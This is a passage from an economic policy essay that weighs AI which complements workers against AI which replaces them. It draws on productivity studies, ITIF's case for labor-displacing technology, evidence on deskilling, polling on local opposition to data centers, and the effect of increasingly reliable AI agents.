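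Gains like these do not always carry over to more complicated work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on their own software projects. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had sped them up. AI has improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current tools, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers and found that by 2024 chatbots had saved users an average of about 3% of their time and had no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

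Long cites a finding by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) that countries where more firms use AI produce more per hour of work. The causation may run the other way, because productive countries can more easily afford new technology. The finding also covers every use of AI, including those that replace workers.

These studies compare having AI with not having it. They show that AI that helps workers can raise productivity, but not that it raises productivity more than AI that replaces workers would. A better test would give similar firms one kind of tool or the other, then follow everyone who worked there at the start, including those who lost their jobs.

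### Atkinson's reply

According to ITIF's summary of his article in National Review, ITIF founder Robert Atkinson argues that every AI application that raises productivity is in the national interest, whether it complements workers or replaces them. In a statement quoted in ITIF's *Inside Schumer’s Workforce and High-Impact AI Forums* (2023), he called AI that replaces workers "critical to boosting needed productivity growth rates".

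ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) applies this reasoning to the MIT economists' paper. If a country needs fewer electricians to install the same amount of cable, the rest can do other work, and total output rises. Tractors displaced farm workers in the same way, and few people would want to give them up. ITIF adds that many of the jobs machines could take are dull or painful. It supports training for displaced workers but warns that a country that suppresses such technology will lose investment and jobs to other countries.

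ITIF exaggerates when it accuses the economists of rejecting four of their five types of technology. They reject none, and call the effect of three on workers ambiguous. But ITIF's main point about output is sound. Its *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025) adds that technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. Yet Americans did not run out of work, so much of the new work must have come from people spending what they saved on cheaper goods.

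The reply is weaker on what happens to the workers. ITIF cites government figures in which about 66% of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, and most of those in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. That leaves about a third without work. Even if 60% of those with new jobs matched their old pay, that would be only about 40 of every 100 people who had lost a job. The figures also cover layoffs of all kinds, and finding a new job would be harder if AI were automating many occupations at once.

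These losses could be severe for the people affected but small for the country as a whole. Suppose automation adds 1.5% to output every year, while disruption keeps output 3% lower than it would otherwise be. The country is ahead after about two years, and its gains keep growing while the loss stays the same. So a government concerned only with total output has little reason to avoid automation, unless displacement keeps accelerating or many people never work again.

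The politics could be more important than the economics. In the repair shop, the mechanics lose $2.4 million a year, which gives them a strong reason to vote against the technology, while passengers may notice only slightly cheaper tickets. Atkinson's argument is therefore strongest for a country that compensates the losers well enough to keep their support, or whose government can ignore them.

### Keeping a skilled workforce

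If Jeffrey Ding is right that widespread skills determine which country gains most from a new technology, it matters a good deal whether people gain or lose skills by using AI. Both can happen. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer service agents still did better during AI outages than they had before they started using the AI, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

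Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. An ordinary chatbot raised the students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints rather than answers largely avoided the harm. After Polish clinics started using AI in colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics introduced AI. That study was observational, so other changes in the clinics may have contributed. The Turkish results support the MIT economists' view that a tool's design matters, and their proposal to fund research on design.

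Fewer beginners may also get the chance to learn at work. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The losses were mostly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

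A firm has less reason to train beginners than the country does, because the people it trains may leave for a competitor. In the past, firms trained many beginners anyway because they needed someone to do the simple work. If AI does that work, each firm can save money by hiring only experienced people, and the country may have too few of them ten years later.

A government can respond by paying for apprenticeships without influencing the design of AI. ITIF supports more training too, though mainly for people who have already lost their jobs. The two sides could therefore agree most easily on the skills argument, although neither has shown how much a country's position would improve with extra training.

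### Resistance to data centers

American opposition to data centers has become an obstacle to building AI. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), citing the tracking group Data Center Watch, reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The number fell to 45, worth $68 billion, in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

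Many of these projects are only delayed. Construction of a $16 billion data center began in Saline, Michigan, weeks after residents had voted against it. Cancellations are rarer but have also increased. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a separate count by the climate company Relae, which found that opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments rejected or banned 11 of them, and developers withdrew the other five.

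Some governments now restrict data centers before anyone proposes a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes moratoriums and other temporary restrictions from Alaska to Florida, and New York has imposed one statewide on the largest data centers. If this continues, it could reduce America's advantage in computing power, which many arguments about its lead in AI depend on.

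American opinion has turned quickly against local data centers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby, while 53% opposed a nearby nuclear power plant. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) put opposition at 61% in a summer survey of 1,320 adults, up from 49% in the spring. Annenberg let people say they had no preference, which may be why its figures are lower than Gallup's.

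Pro-worker policy would help only if people oppose data centers because they fear for their jobs. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of water, energy or other resources, and far fewer mentioned AI itself. Jobs were the most common reason for supporting data centers, mentioned by 55% of supporters. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) likewise found that more people thought data centers were good for local jobs (25%) than bad for them (15%).

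People mention AI more often when a survey question includes it. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 44% said they would think about job losses from AI or automation, and 59% said they would think about higher energy or water prices. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes a poll of 2,007 adults in which 42% supported building more data centers for uses such as online banking, but 31% for training AI models.

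Researchers disagree about whether people oppose data centers because of the facilities themselves or because of the AI industry. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports a survey from November 2025 in which Americans judged data centers much as they judged other large industrial projects. In a randomized experiment reported in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills on their own merits, but judged data centers by what they thought of the AI industry. Attitudes may have changed between the two studies, but Annenberg found that general views of AI stayed the same during the months when opposition to data centers rose by 12 points, so growing dislike of AI probably doesn't explain that rise.

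People who use AI aren't much more favorable toward it. In the Annenberg survey, 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, as did 64% of people who never used AI. The MIT economists cite a survey in which 42% of workers who used AI at work expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30% of those who did not use it. Appeals to national rivalry may not win support either, since far more Americans told Annenberg that AI would hurt the country in its competition with China than that it would help.

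The most encouraging result for reformers concerns safety rather than jobs. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center that came without AI rules, but only 38% would if it came with safety guardrails. The institute campaigns for such rules, and the guardrails were hypothetical, which makes them easy to approve of. A similar poll could test the worker argument by offering voters guaranteed retraining or a share of the profits. Until then, cheaper electricity seems at least as likely to win people over as pro-worker AI.

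ITIF's poll also creates a problem for ITIF's position on displacement. Its president, Daniel Castro, warns that America will not succeed in AI if Americans oppose the infrastructure it needs. The pollster who worked with ITIF attributes part of the opposition to growing concern about AI in general. If fear of losing jobs is a significant part of that concern, a policy that welcomes displacement could make data centers harder to build, even if Atkinson is right about productivity.

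### When agents work alone for a day

AI agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This challenges the MIT economists' case, which relies heavily on AI being unreliable. They argue that an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it often makes mistakes. In February 2026 they still considered AGI distant.

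People who think agents undermine the complementary path can point to a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which the economists themselves cite. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together helped when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, a country that insists on keeping people involved could therefore give up productivity that its rivals gain.

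The other answer is that someone still has to choose the tasks, check the results and take responsibility for them. Suppose an agent attempts a task that takes a person eight hours, and the person spends an hour checking its work and redoes the task if the agent has failed. At a 50% success rate, each task takes the person five hours on average. At 90%, it takes 1.8 hours, so one person can complete more than four times as many tasks as without the agent.

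That person's judgment is worth more than before, which is what pro-worker AI is supposed to achieve. But unless customers want over four times as much work, the employer needs fewer people. If the agent becomes so reliable that nobody has to check it, the employer may not need anyone for these tasks. So agents could first make experts more valuable and later replace them, perhaps within a few years.

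AI should complement workers for longer in jobs that computer agents can't do alone. Electricians and nurses, for example, have to be physically present, though better robots would eventually weaken that protection. The MIT economists suspect that pro-worker AI has more potential for people without degrees than for office workers.

Because AI may change this rapidly, some of their policies are safer choices than others. A government that spends five years developing an AI assistant for patent examiners may find that an agent can do most of the examining before the assistant is ready. Taxing labor and software equally carries less of that risk, because companies can keep adjusting as AI changes.
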